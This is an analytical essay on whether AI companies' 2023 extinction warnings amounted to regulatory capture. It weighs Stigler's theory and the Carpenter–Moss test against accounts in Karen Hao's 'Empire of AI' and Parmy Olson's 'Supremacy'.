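# Regulatory capture and the 2023 AI policy turn in books about OpenAI and DeepMind

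## The events of 2023, the books, and what regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it governs. Critics have accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI developers, of this. In 2023 the heads of all three warned that AI could cause human extinction, while governments were beginning to write rules for the most powerful models. Some books about the companies argue that the warnings shaped those rules in the companies' favour. Others portray the same executives as sincere, divided, or unable to stop developing AI because their competitors would not.

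### The 2023 policy turn

The 2023 policy turn took place between May and November. On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside witnesses from IBM and New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He wanted oversight to focus on the few firms able to train the largest models, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included reporting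 duties for developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk. During the same months EU legislators were negotiating duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

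Officials in all three places considered frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Much of the surrounding discussion treated AI policy mainly as a way to prevent human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics of this framing wanted governments to address present harms such as bias, copyright infringement, lost work and loss of privacy.

### The books

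*Supremacy* (2024), by the Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson, is about the rivalry between Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and their laboratories' dependence on Microsoft and Google. *Empire of AI* (2025), by the reporter Karen Hao, is a history of OpenAI. Hao thought well of the company when she began covering it, but came to see it as an imperial enterprise that runs on other people's data, badly paid labour, energy and water. *The Optimist* (2025), by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, is a biography of Altman.

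Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Hassabis and a history of DeepMind. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, and also with detractors such as Mustafa Suleyman, Hassabis's estranged co-founder. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) covers the whole industry's attempt to build machines that replace human labour. Lovely treats that attempt as a problem of political economy, as Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), observes. He concludes that the only adequate answer is to stop. In *Sam Altman Would Hate It*, his announcement of the book, he names among his interviewees several of the researchers who most fear extinction.

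When motive is in dispute, it matters whom an author had access to. Thirty hours with an executive mainly provide his own account of himself, while current and former staff provide their interpretations of him, which may reflect their grievances. Neither is a record of what he wanted from a senator in May 2023.

### What counts as capture

The theory behind the accusation dates from 1971, when George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set it out in "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He proposed that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The common view had been that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on it, but the idea has been associated with him since.

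Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which firms lack. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new rivals, hold down substitute products or fix prices. A subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, so an industry with political strength will usually prefer to control entry rather than take cash. Stigler's examples came from licensed trades. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly American trunk routes, had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

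He also tested the idea on truck weight limits, which every state had in the early 1930s, when American railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Stigler reasoned that limits would be looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, because trucks threatened the railways less there. All three predictions held, and together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He argued that the public puts up with such rules because voting on each one would be far too costly, so voters must leave the matter to representatives with wide discretion, and because each voter has little at stake while each firm has a great deal.

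The closest equivalent to an airline certificate in AI is licensing, which forbids building or releasing certain models without a government permit. According to Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), most people who speak of capture in AI have this kind of barrier in mind.

Stigler's method has a weakness that is directly relevant to the events of 2023. In a later note he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this reasoning, if a rule helped the railways, they must have intended it to. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian of economic policy David Moss reject this inference. They cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. An industry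 may gain from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry.

Their own definition therefore requires that the shift away from the public interest come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Whoever alleges capture ought to do three things:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
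- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Motive does not meet the last requirement, since nearly every firm has a motive to want convenient rules, and a striking document may not meet it either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be made useful to the railways and would come to share their view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested man predicted, not what the commission then did. Leaked emails from AI companies have the same limitation.

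This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss find proof of industry intent elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they regard as perhaps the best American case. They concede that their test may miss real capture, but accept that risk because they think false diagnoses are far more common. The events of 2023 are recent and much of the correspondence is still private, so a failure to meet the test is weak evidence that no capture occurred.

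They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no rule or a wholly new one, and weak if the industry has reduced the rule's benefit but the public still gains on balance. A rule that OpenAI shaped to its advantage could therefore still be better than no rule.

The public interest is the hardest part of the test to establish. Engstrom (2013), who calls for more rigour in discussing capture, observes that the charge always depends on a difficult judgement about what policy would have been without the industry's influence. For AI, there is no agreed answer. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, just after the policy turn, and collected 14 distinct goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that settles little because the dispute is over which harms to prevent.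 Two people can agree on every fact about a rule for frontier models and still disagree on whether it resulted from capture, if one thinks extinction is a real danger and the other thinks it is a fantasy.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincere belief does not rule out capture. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When he joined a White House council in 1976 to review costly regulations, he expected businesses to oppose them, but he found firms that feared he might remove some. He based his explanation on the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut their competitors one day a week. The bootleggers profited from laws that the Baptists publicly justified, and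 neither group had to deceive the other or even meet it.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, has applied Yandle's scheme to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists, which would make the companies the bootleggers. The fit is imperfect because some people in 2023 belonged to both groups, such as an executive who signed the extinction statement and ran a company that stood to gain from strict rules. Yandle's theory explains how a coalition of separate groups holds together, but it can't be used to tell which motive moved a person who had both.

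### Three ways a firm can gain

Stigler wrote about barriers to rivals, but a firm can also profit when rules are weak, or when officials are busy with something else.

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make a rule, or its enforcement, less strict than the public interest requires. They think this has been the more typical form of capture in recent decades, partly because a whole industry can unite behind lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry divides it into winners and losers. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that capture would leave AI with weaker rules or none at all. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods of capture into 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red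 tape, and that the national interest forbids it. The count describes press coverage and does not measure how much capture took place. All of these justifications are arguments against rules, whereas an executive who asks the Senate for oversight appears to be arguing for them.

A firm may accept a burdensome rule because the rule will burden its competitors more. Suppose a rule requires every chatbot maker, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on an outside audit and a compliance office.

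| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $5,000 million | $40 million |
| Profit before the rule (20% of sales) | $1,000 million | $8 million |
| Cost of the rule | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of sales | 0.2% | 25% |
| Profit after the rule | $990 million | a loss of $2 million |

The small firm closes or sells itself. The large firm has still lost $10 million, and at the same profit margin it needs $50 million in new sales to recover that, which is more than this one rival ever had. But if the rule drives out five such rivals with combined sales of $200 million, and half of that business goes to the large firm, it earns an extra $20 million and ends up $10 million ahead. So a fixed cost always strengthens the large firm relative to its smaller rivals, but it raises the large firm's profits only if enough customers switch to it.

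Real rules work this way without anyone planning it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), which summarises the economist Sam Peltzman, gives two American examples: large drug companies bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators, and the bank rules of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. Both sets of rules may be good for the public on balance.

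A compute threshold can reverse the result. If the rule applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the small firm's models fall below it, the large firm pays $10 million and the small firm pays nothing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that such protection lasts, because as the frontier advances, a fixed threshold comes to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He also mentions that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot monitor what people do with them, so a duty to monitor use could shut these developers out however rich they were.

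It is unclear how much this matters at the frontier. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition. In one of them, an economist dismissed barriers to entry as irrelevant to "billion-dollar training runs". A $10 million audit would indeed add only one per cent to the cost of a billion dollars of computing. But a licence that officials can refuse could still be a barrier, since money alone may not buy it.

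*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how a firm might bring about such a rule. Legislators know less about the technology than the companies do and ask them for help. The companies offer their internal practices as the standard, and competitors who work differently, or have less money, struggle to meet it. Dickinson opposes most new technology law, and his argument shows that companies have an opportunity to influence rules this way, but it doesn't establish whether any did so in 2023.

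Warnings about extinction may help AI companies by drawing legislators' attention away from other rules. Legislators have limited time and staff, so if they spend a year on extinction, a company may escape a copyright or privacy law that would have cost it more than any audit. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named it more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 of 17 interviews. Their examples were mainly talk of an arms race with China, the economic importance of AI developers, and a supposed choice between safety and innovation. One expert complained that a fixation on generated text and images let police, military and surveillance uses go unexamined. The paper's examples of agenda-setting do not include extinction warnings, which is weak evidence, from a small sample, against the view that such warnings were the industry's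 main way of influencing policy.

### The intent claim and the effect claim

The recurring accusation in the books combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The intent claim is that executives raised extinction risk to obtain rules that suited them. The effect claim is that extinction talk moved rules or attention in the companies' favour, whatever the executives intended. If only the second is true, the companies benefited without that intent; if only the first is, they tried and failed. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires both, as well as harm to the public. Even a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture, in their view, only if it hurt the public and firms deliberately set out to produce it for private gain.

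The best evidence for the intent claim would be a document from 2023 or earlier in which an executive or lobbyist connects the warnings to a rule the company wanted. Without such a document, a pattern would still be some evidence: warnings that began when legislation became a prospect, private lobbying against duties the company praised in public, or support for regulation that ended once a bill seemed likely to impose binding requirements. Evidence against the claim would include the same warnings made in private years earlier by people who had nothing to sell, and support for rules that cost the company more than its rivals. Proof that an executive believed the warnings would weaken the claim without refuting it, since a person can believe a warning and still use it for gain. Later conduct is ambiguous because people who meant what they said in May 2023 may have changed their minds or given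 in to investors.

Testing the effect claim doesn't require knowing what anyone was thinking. Its supporters would have to show that the rules of 2023 burdened the companies less than their rivals, that drafts changed after the companies intervened, or that money, staff and legislative time went to extinction risk instead of to present harms. The claim is weaker if the new duties fell mainly on the largest developers, or if work on privacy, bias and copyright went ahead as fast as it would have otherwise. That last comparison uses Engstrom's counterfactual again. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and governments would have turned to AI in 2023 even without any talk of extinction, so the effect to look for is how that talk changed what they did.

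Those who allege regulatory capture have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these charges, including those from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open-weight models and had reason to fear licensing. These interests do not make the charge false. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy was captured at that point, though many worried about how much influence the industry already had.

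## Karen Hao's account in Empire of AI

Karen Hao is a reporter and has no AI business that a licensing requirement could hurt. According to Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*, she conducted about 300 interviews with some 260 people, around 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. Altman refused to be interviewed. OpenAI had disliked a profile of the company that Hao published in 2020, and it would not speak to her for three years. It later agreed to arrange interviews for the book, then backed out after the board fired Altman and took him back in November 2023. In The Diary Of CEO's *AI Whistleblower*, a podcast interview of March 2026, she said she had sent the company 40 pages of requests for comment and allowed more than a month for a reply. She therefore had to learn about Altman's aims from documents, his public statements and people around him, some of whom admire him while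 others think he manipulated them.

Hao makes her argument about regulation in chapter 13, "The Two Prophets". The prophets are Altman, who promised abundance in public, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who foretold catastrophe inside the company. She argues that Altman got Congress to worry about machines that did not yet exist, and that officials preoccupied with China found this worry useful. The policy that followed targeted future models and did little about the harms OpenAI's products were already causing.

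### The hearing of 16 May 2023

According to an unofficial online summary of Hao's book, the chapter argues that Altman's company had much to account for when he appeared before the Senate. He told senators that AI could help cure disease and solve climate change, and he asked them to regulate it. In Hao's account, he shifted their attention from copyright, job losses, privacy and the secrecy of training data to catastrophic risk and licensing for extremely powerful models, and legislators who should have been supervising OpenAI began to treat him as their guide.

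The argument is strongest when it compares the products each kind of rule would have covered. A copyright or privacy law would have applied to ChatGPT as OpenAI was selling it that week, and a licence for much larger models to something OpenAI had yet to build.

In Hao's telling, Altman succeeded because he seemed visionary and reasonable and appeared to have nothing to gain, not through a crude trick. He told the senators that he was paid only enough to cover his health insurance. According to the summary, his sincerity briefly moved even Gary Marcus, the witness from New York University and a well-known critic of the industry's claims. The hearing transcript supports this, since Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was plain to see from the next seat.

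Marcus later changed his mind. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), he argues that technology companies manipulate both public opinion and government policy. He still wants strong regulation, including a dedicated AI agency, but objects to the companies' influence over the rules. His change of mind carries some weight because he had been a sympathetic witness with a close view. But he based it on what OpenAI did later, and he had no private knowledge of what Altman wanted in May 2023.

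The transcript only partly fits Hao's account of a redirected hearing. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic senator who chaired it, brought up extinction by reading out a sentence Altman wrote in 2015, then said that his own nightmare was the loss of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman spoke of significant harm to the world only after Blumenthal invited him to reply. Other senators asked about musicians' copyright and elections. Altman did propose licensing for the most capable models, which is probably what most people remember from the hearing, so Hao may be right about the impression he left. But the senators were already interested in catastrophe when he arrived, and they continued to pursue other issues.

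According to the summary, a group of Hollywood concept artists had come to Washington the same day to explain how image generators threatened their livelihoods. Congressional offices bumped their meetings, while Altman got the hearing and a dinner. This is the chapter's most concrete evidence of unequal access. It presumably comes from the artists, who would know that their meetings were bumped but might not know why.

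The artists' lost meetings have less to do with extinction than their place in the chapter suggests. As head of the company behind ChatGPT, Altman would have filled congressional diaries that month even if he had talked only about cancer. To support the effect claim, the episode would have to show that fear of catastrophe, rather than Altman's fame, pushed the artists aside. It would count as evidence if, for example, staff had dropped a bill on training data to work on licensing. The lost meetings instead support a different but real grievance about who could get a hearing in Washington.

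### China and the compute threshold

After the Senate, Hao turns to the Department of Commerce, which runs American export controls. OpenAI had long justified its speed and secrecy by arguing that someone worse might develop powerful AI first. Hao told The Intercept (2026), which is a party to a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, that this rival was Google in the early years and later China. The argument implies that powerful models should be kept in the right hands, and each company that uses it means its own. Hao contends that this way of thinking passed from OpenAI into American government policy.

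Hao finds Commerce officials especially receptive. They feared that China would build frontier models and that American developers would release open-weight models, which export controls could not restrict. They saw rules for the most powerful models as prudent security policy.

Hao had reported on this at the time in *The New AI Panic*, an October 2023 article for the *Atlantic*. She wrote that the department was considering export controls on a broad class of general-purpose AI programs. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The article is decent evidence that officials were considering the idea, but much weaker evidence about who gave it to them.

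Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the Biden administration was already restricting China's access to advanced chips and expertise for its own reasons. The policy came partly from concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that rivals humans across the board, and from a belief that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. The main chip controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared and seven months before Altman testified. They support Hao's broader case, because ideas from the AGI world were evidently shaping policy, but weaken her narrower one, because this was happening before any executive warned the Senate.

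Hao later described the industry's role more bluntly in a 2025 Democracy Now! interview, *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. She said that the chip controls followed Silicon Valley's recommendation, and that the same people wanted Washington not to regulate American firms at all. In chapter 13 of the book, though, the leading firm asks for regulation. Both statements may be true of different companies or different years. An accusation of capture has to specify which firm asked for what, and "Silicon Valley" is too broad a term for that.

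The compute threshold is the best-documented item in the chapter. In July 2023 researchers, some with ties to OpenAI and Microsoft, published "Frontier AI Regulation". Palladium's *Frontier Panic* dates the "frontier model" as a formal category to about this time. Also in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Hao traces the figure of 10^26 floating-point operations of training computation from the July paper to President Biden's executive order at the end of October.

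Hao thinks the figure had little science behind it. Some of the paper's co-authors lacked full confidence in the approach. Other researchers, including Deborah Raji, objected that nobody can infer how dangerous a model is from its scale alone, since its abilities also depend on its design, training data, later fine-tuning and who has access to it. Hao argues that officials adopted the number anyway because it was easy to write into a rule and experts had put their names to it.

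The paper and the order are public, so their sequence is not in doubt. Hao appears to have learned of the co-authors' misgivings through interviews. The causal claim is that officials took the threshold from this group, would not have arrived at something similar without it, and liked it partly because the companies did. This is an inference, though a reasonable one. It does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith, and the co-authors' disagreements about their own proposal make a coordinated plan seem less likely.

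During the same months, people in AI were arguing over open-weight models. One camp wanted developers to keep powerful models closed so that criminals and hostile states could not use them. Its opponents replied that outside scientists need open models to check the companies' claims, measure environmental costs and do safety research. Hao adds that open collaboration had in practice strengthened the American lead. She thinks the closed camp gained ground because its case suited both national-security officials and the firms best placed to build giant proprietary models.

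Her account comes closest here to Stigler's theory, which covers firms that try to hold down substitute products. The executive order called for a study of open-weight models but did not restrict them, so by the end of 2023 the closed-model camp had gained official attention but no barrier to its rivals.

### One creed, two factions

In chapter 10, *Gods and Demons*, Hao explains why people in the industry talk about extinction. She starts before ChatGPT, with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good. Their central tool is expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If one project is certain to save 5,000 lives and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people alive, the second has the higher expected value, at 8,000 lives. The gap widens enormously for anyone who also counts the future generations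 that extinction would prevent. Hao stresses that this reasoning can put a risk at the top of the list however improbable it is. The movement put rogue AI there, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The movement then attracted money from large donors, including Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. By the estimates Hao uses, funding for AI safety research linked to the movement passed $100 million in each of 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged members to take jobs at the leading laboratories, especially those that seemed to need watching, and new recruits joined both Anthropic and OpenAI. The movement's funders and the laboratories also had personal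 ties. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, later married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Effective accelerationism began as a joke at the expense of effective altruists and became a serious rival movement. Its members regard technical progress as a moral duty and want AI as fast as possible. People in San Francisco called the two sides Doomers and Boomers. Hao's central claim about their motives is that they were "preaching from the same bible". Both treated AGI as nearly inevitable, focused on the distant future, and claimed the moral authority to keep AI in the hands of their own believers.

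If Hao is right, Yandle's distinction between Baptists and bootleggers becomes harder to draw, because in the circles she describes, the moral case is itself a reason for particular people to control the technology.

Hao's own reporting makes it hard to believe that anyone invented extinction risk to persuade the Senate. By 2021 the idea had donors, forums and its own vocabulary, including "p(doom)" for the estimated chance of catastrophe. She writes that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to lead Anthropic, took the danger very seriously, and she presents his disagreement with Altman about it as a cause of the split. According to the summary of her book, Sutskever spoke matter-of-factly about needing a bunker before OpenAI released AGI, and he once burned an effigy of a dangerous AGI in front of colleagues. These details are strong evidence that some of the company's leaders were frightened,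 because Hao is so critical of it elsewhere.

Hao reports that many of the people around Altman could not tell which side he was on, and cited occasions when he had sympathised with each. She describes two interpretations, neither of which establishes what he believed. The charitable ones thought he was doing the difficult job of representing everybody in his company. Many Doomers came to think that he had taken projects begun in the name of safety, including research on how models improve with scale and the method of training them on human feedback, and turned them into products.

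The claim that both factions wanted control fits some Doomers badly. Hao writes that the wider safety community included people who wanted to slam on the brakes. Somebody who wants every laboratory to stop, including OpenAI and Anthropic, is not trying to reserve the technology for people who share their beliefs. Her description fits Anthropic much better, since its founders thought AI might devastate civilisation and went on to build it. She says Amodei wanted to speed up AI's development while holding back its adoption. Hao could answer that even a halt requires somebody to decide who may start again, and that the public would have no say in choosing that person. That worry is fair, but it applies to any strict rule about a dangerous technology.

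Hao also doubts that anything real lies behind the creed. Scientists have no agreed definition of human intelligence, she argues, so companies can define AGI however they please. She cites a 2025 survey in which three-quarters of AI researchers said the field was not on a path to AGI. A survey can't settle whether they are right, and the policy she criticises didn't depend on AGI. As Palladium notes, the July 2023 paper defined frontier models by dangerous capabilities severe enough to threaten public safety. A model could have those capabilities without matching human intelligence in general. A reader who thinks they were a serious prospect in 2023 will think the Senate was doing its job when it asked about them.

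### Motive in the interviews

Since the book came out in May 2025, Hao has spoken about motive many times and has sometimes gone further than she did in print. In the 2025 interview with Amy Goodman, she stayed close to chapter 10, saying that one faction expects utopia and the other destruction, and that both "conclude that they need to be the ones to control the technology". Goodman suggested that Altman's warning to Congress had protected him because people saw him as a prophet. Hao said only "Right" before moving on to how OpenAI began.

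Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, sets out the historical comparison between AI companies and European colonisers. The colonisers took resources in the name of saving souls, and AI companies justify their expansion by saying that AGI will benefit all humanity. On this comparison, a colony takes land whether or not its missionaries are sincere.

In January 2026, Hao told The Intercept that the industry includes both "political actors" who use stories about AGI to gain power and "genuine cohorts of people who believe". She said that money alone could not explain the industry, and that colonialism had also combined capital and ideology. She was firmest about Altman, who in her view redefines AGI to suit each audience. She said he promises consumers a wonderful digital assistant, but tells Congress that AGI will cure cancer and eradicate poverty "to try and ward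 off the regulation".

That last remark is the clearest statement of regulatory motive in any of these interviews, and it concerns promises of abundance and does not mention extinction. In chapter 13, Altman combines promises with warnings that steer senators towards licensing. In the interview, the promises alone are supposed to keep regulation away. A chief executive might well try both approaches, but evidence that Altman promised cures to avoid rules does not show that he predicted catastrophe to obtain them.

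Hao spoke most strongly about the warnings themselves in March 2026, on The Diary Of A CEO. The host asked whether AI executives know that they may be summoning a demon. She answered that listeners should take such statements as "an act of speech to persuade other people" to hand over power and resources, not as genuine predictions. In her view, executives need both the good and bad prophecies to argue that they alone should control the technology.

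A few minutes later Hao qualified this a good deal. She compared the executives to Paul Atreides, the hero of the novel *Dune*, who arrives on a planet where people are awaiting a messiah. He plays the part knowing it is a myth, but after living it long enough he is no longer sure. Hao thinks many AI executives "lose themselves in the myth" in the same way. She said that Amodei, for example, is making myth when he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, but that if asked whether he believed the figure, he would honestly say yes.

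This theory is subtler than the charge that executives are lying. It predicts that the useful story comes first and the belief later, but Hao's own book suggests the reverse for Amodei. She shows him taking the danger seriously while he was still at OpenAI, and leaving partly because of it, before there was an Anthropic brand to protect. Anthropic did later make a selling point of its caution, as she says, but that is consistent with its founders already believing in the danger.

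The theory fits Altman better, and Hao's evidence is a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Hao says that until then he had mostly talked about engineered viruses, and that the new language closely matched what Elon Musk was saying at the time. She concludes that Altman was writing for "an audience of one", because he wanted Musk as a co-founder of OpenAI. The two men's words are similar, but Altman's purpose is Hao's inference. He might have come round to a view that was spreading among people he knew, including Musk. If she is right, the post is an early case of Altman warning of extinction to get something he wanted, though he was after a famous partner and his money, and no regulation was in prospect.

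Hao also cites internal documents. On the podcast, she said they show executives keenly aware of how to win public support with dazzling demonstrations and a mission that sounds good. According to the summary of her second chapter, OpenAI's founders discussed in their correspondence how a promise of openness would win goodwill and help with recruiting, and they recognised very early that they might have to retreat from it. That is good evidence that they chose public ideals partly for their usefulness. But it concerns openness rather than extinction risk, and Hao has described no document in which somebody at OpenAI proposes to frighten legislators into passing a rule.

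The book contains one sign that Altman watched how talk of safety affected regulators. In October 2023, according to the summary, he telephoned Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member, to complain about an academic paper of hers. He said its comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic could look bad while OpenAI was under regulatory scrutiny. Altman was managing his company's reputation with officials, as most chief executives would, and the call reveals little about why he had warned them of catastrophe five months earlier.

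Hao is sometimes open about where her reporting stops and her inference begins. In 2025, soon after Altman testified again, Republicans in Congress proposed to bar states from regulating AI. Hao told Democracy Now! that she had not reported on how the provision came about, but said in the same sentence that its timing was "not a coincidence". Supporters of the provision were echoing Altman's language, which suggests he may have influenced it. But many companies wanted the same thing that spring, and the timing alone can't show that he caused the proposal.

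Hao makes both the intent claim and the effect claim, but they are not equally well supported. The effect claim is the main subject of chapter 13, and public documents support part of it. Her intent claim covers more than regulation. She thinks executives use warnings of extinction to gain capital, deference and control of the technology, with favourable regulation as one benefit among several. Some of that may be true even if no executive ever connected a warning to a particular law.

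She also holds a third position, under which sincerity matters less to her than to Carpenter and Moss. When the podcast's host asked whether some AI executives have a stronger moral compass than others, she said she did not think the answer truly mattered. A few people are making decisions for billions who have no say, and replacing them with nicer people would not change that. This argument about democratic legitimacy could be correct even if every executive meant what they said in 2023, and in that case it would not be an argument about regulatory capture.

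### Objections and replies

The podcast's host objected to a central part of Hao's theory. He said AI companies are always raising money, and nobody can raise money while telling people there is a one-in-four chance of ruining their children's future. Hao replied that Amodei does exactly this. The host said Altman had been doing it less. Hao agreed, and said each executive projects the brand he needs.

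That reply weakens the theory, because if an executive who warns of catastrophe is building a myth and one who stops warning is adjusting his brand, no behaviour could count against it. Stigler's method had the same fault. Hao could make her theory testable by saying in advance what pattern of warnings would count against it, though chapter 13 covers too short a period for such a test.

Other critics have attacked the book's larger thesis. City Journal calls Hao one of the most articulate proponents of the view that AI takes more than it gives, and regards that view as a case of an old suspicion of wealthy industrialists. This partly fits the book's mood, but it has no bearing on whether the history of the compute threshold is accurate.

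The most damaging factual criticism concerns a different chapter. In November 2025 Andy Masley, the director of an effective altruism group in Washington, challenged Hao's figures on water. She had written that a data centre Google planned near Santiago could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local residents. A Chilean government document had given the residents' use in litres instead of cubic metres, which made the figure a thousand times too small. Hao traced the mistake with the agency concerned and issued a correction. The passage now says the centre could use more water than the town's population. She also corrected a passage that confused the water data centres use with the water they evaporate.

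Masley was right, and he belongs to the movement that Hao treats harshly in chapter 10. The episode shows that Hao missed an error in a striking number, but also that she is willing to check a critic's claim and admit a mistake publicly. It gives no particular reason to doubt chapter 13, where the disputed steps concern causes and motives, which arithmetic can't settle.

OpenAI has not answered the book in any detail, and Hao told Big Think that the company had not responded at all. Shortly before publication, Altman posted that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", and recommended two forthcoming books he had taken part in, including Hagey's biography. Hao took the remark about twisting as a reference to her, but it is too general to test against her account of the hearing.

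## Parmy Olson's account in Supremacy

Parmy Olson thinks better of the founders than Hao does, though she is almost as critical of what governments did in 2023. Her book, published in Lithuanian as *Dominavimas* (Olson, 2025), follows Altman and Hassabis from their schooldays to early 2024. Both wanted to build AGI for everyone's benefit, Hassabis by making scientific discoveries with it and Altman by making the world rich. Both also believed a for-profit company should not control it. They gave up that principle in stages because they needed money, computers and researchers that only the largest technology companies could supply.

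Olson had better access to the founders than Hao did. Altman explained his aims to her directly, and she quotes Hassabis and Shane Legg, DeepMind's third founder, alongside many unnamed former employees. In her prologue, she compares Altman and Hassabis with Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse, who fought over the standard for electricity supply. Westinghouse's technology prevailed, but the real winner was General Electric, and she sees Microsoft and Google as its equivalents in AI. In her account, money, naivety and ego all led the two men astray, and each badly wanted to be first.

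In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that somebody ought to build AGI before Google did, and they set up OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, Olson says the cost of powerful systems soon led Altman to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company and make a major deal with Microsoft. DeepMind held out longer against a similar change.

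### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Mark Zuckerberg offered $800 million for it, according to a source of Olson's who knew the terms. Suleyman had proposed that any buyer accept an ethics and safety board with legal power over any superintelligence DeepMind might build. Hassabis and Legg disliked the idea at first but later accepted it. Zuckerberg refused, and the talks collapsed. Google then agreed to the board and to a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology, and paid $650 million.

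The founders took $150 million less than they could have had by dropping the board, which is the best evidence in the book that they cared who would control their work. They also had other reasons to make the deal. Rivals were offering DeepMind's researchers three times their salaries, which put the founders under pressure to sell to somebody, and Larry Page of Google shared their interest in AGI.

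The board met about a year later at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Those present included the three founders, Musk, Page, Google's chief lawyer Kent Walker and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Soon afterwards Google told the founders that it no longer wanted a board. It said that the arrangement was legally impossible and that some members had conflicts of interest, since Musk, for example, was going to support other AI projects. Some of the appointees suspected that Google simply didn't want to give up a profitable technology. They may have been right, but Google's point about Musk was fair, because he co-founded OpenAI that year.

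Google was about to reorganise itself as Alphabet, a group of companies with their own budgets and boards, and it offered to let DeepMind become one of them instead. The founders discussed this with Page and others for a year and a half. DeepMind did not become a separate company, although Verily, Google's life sciences unit, did.

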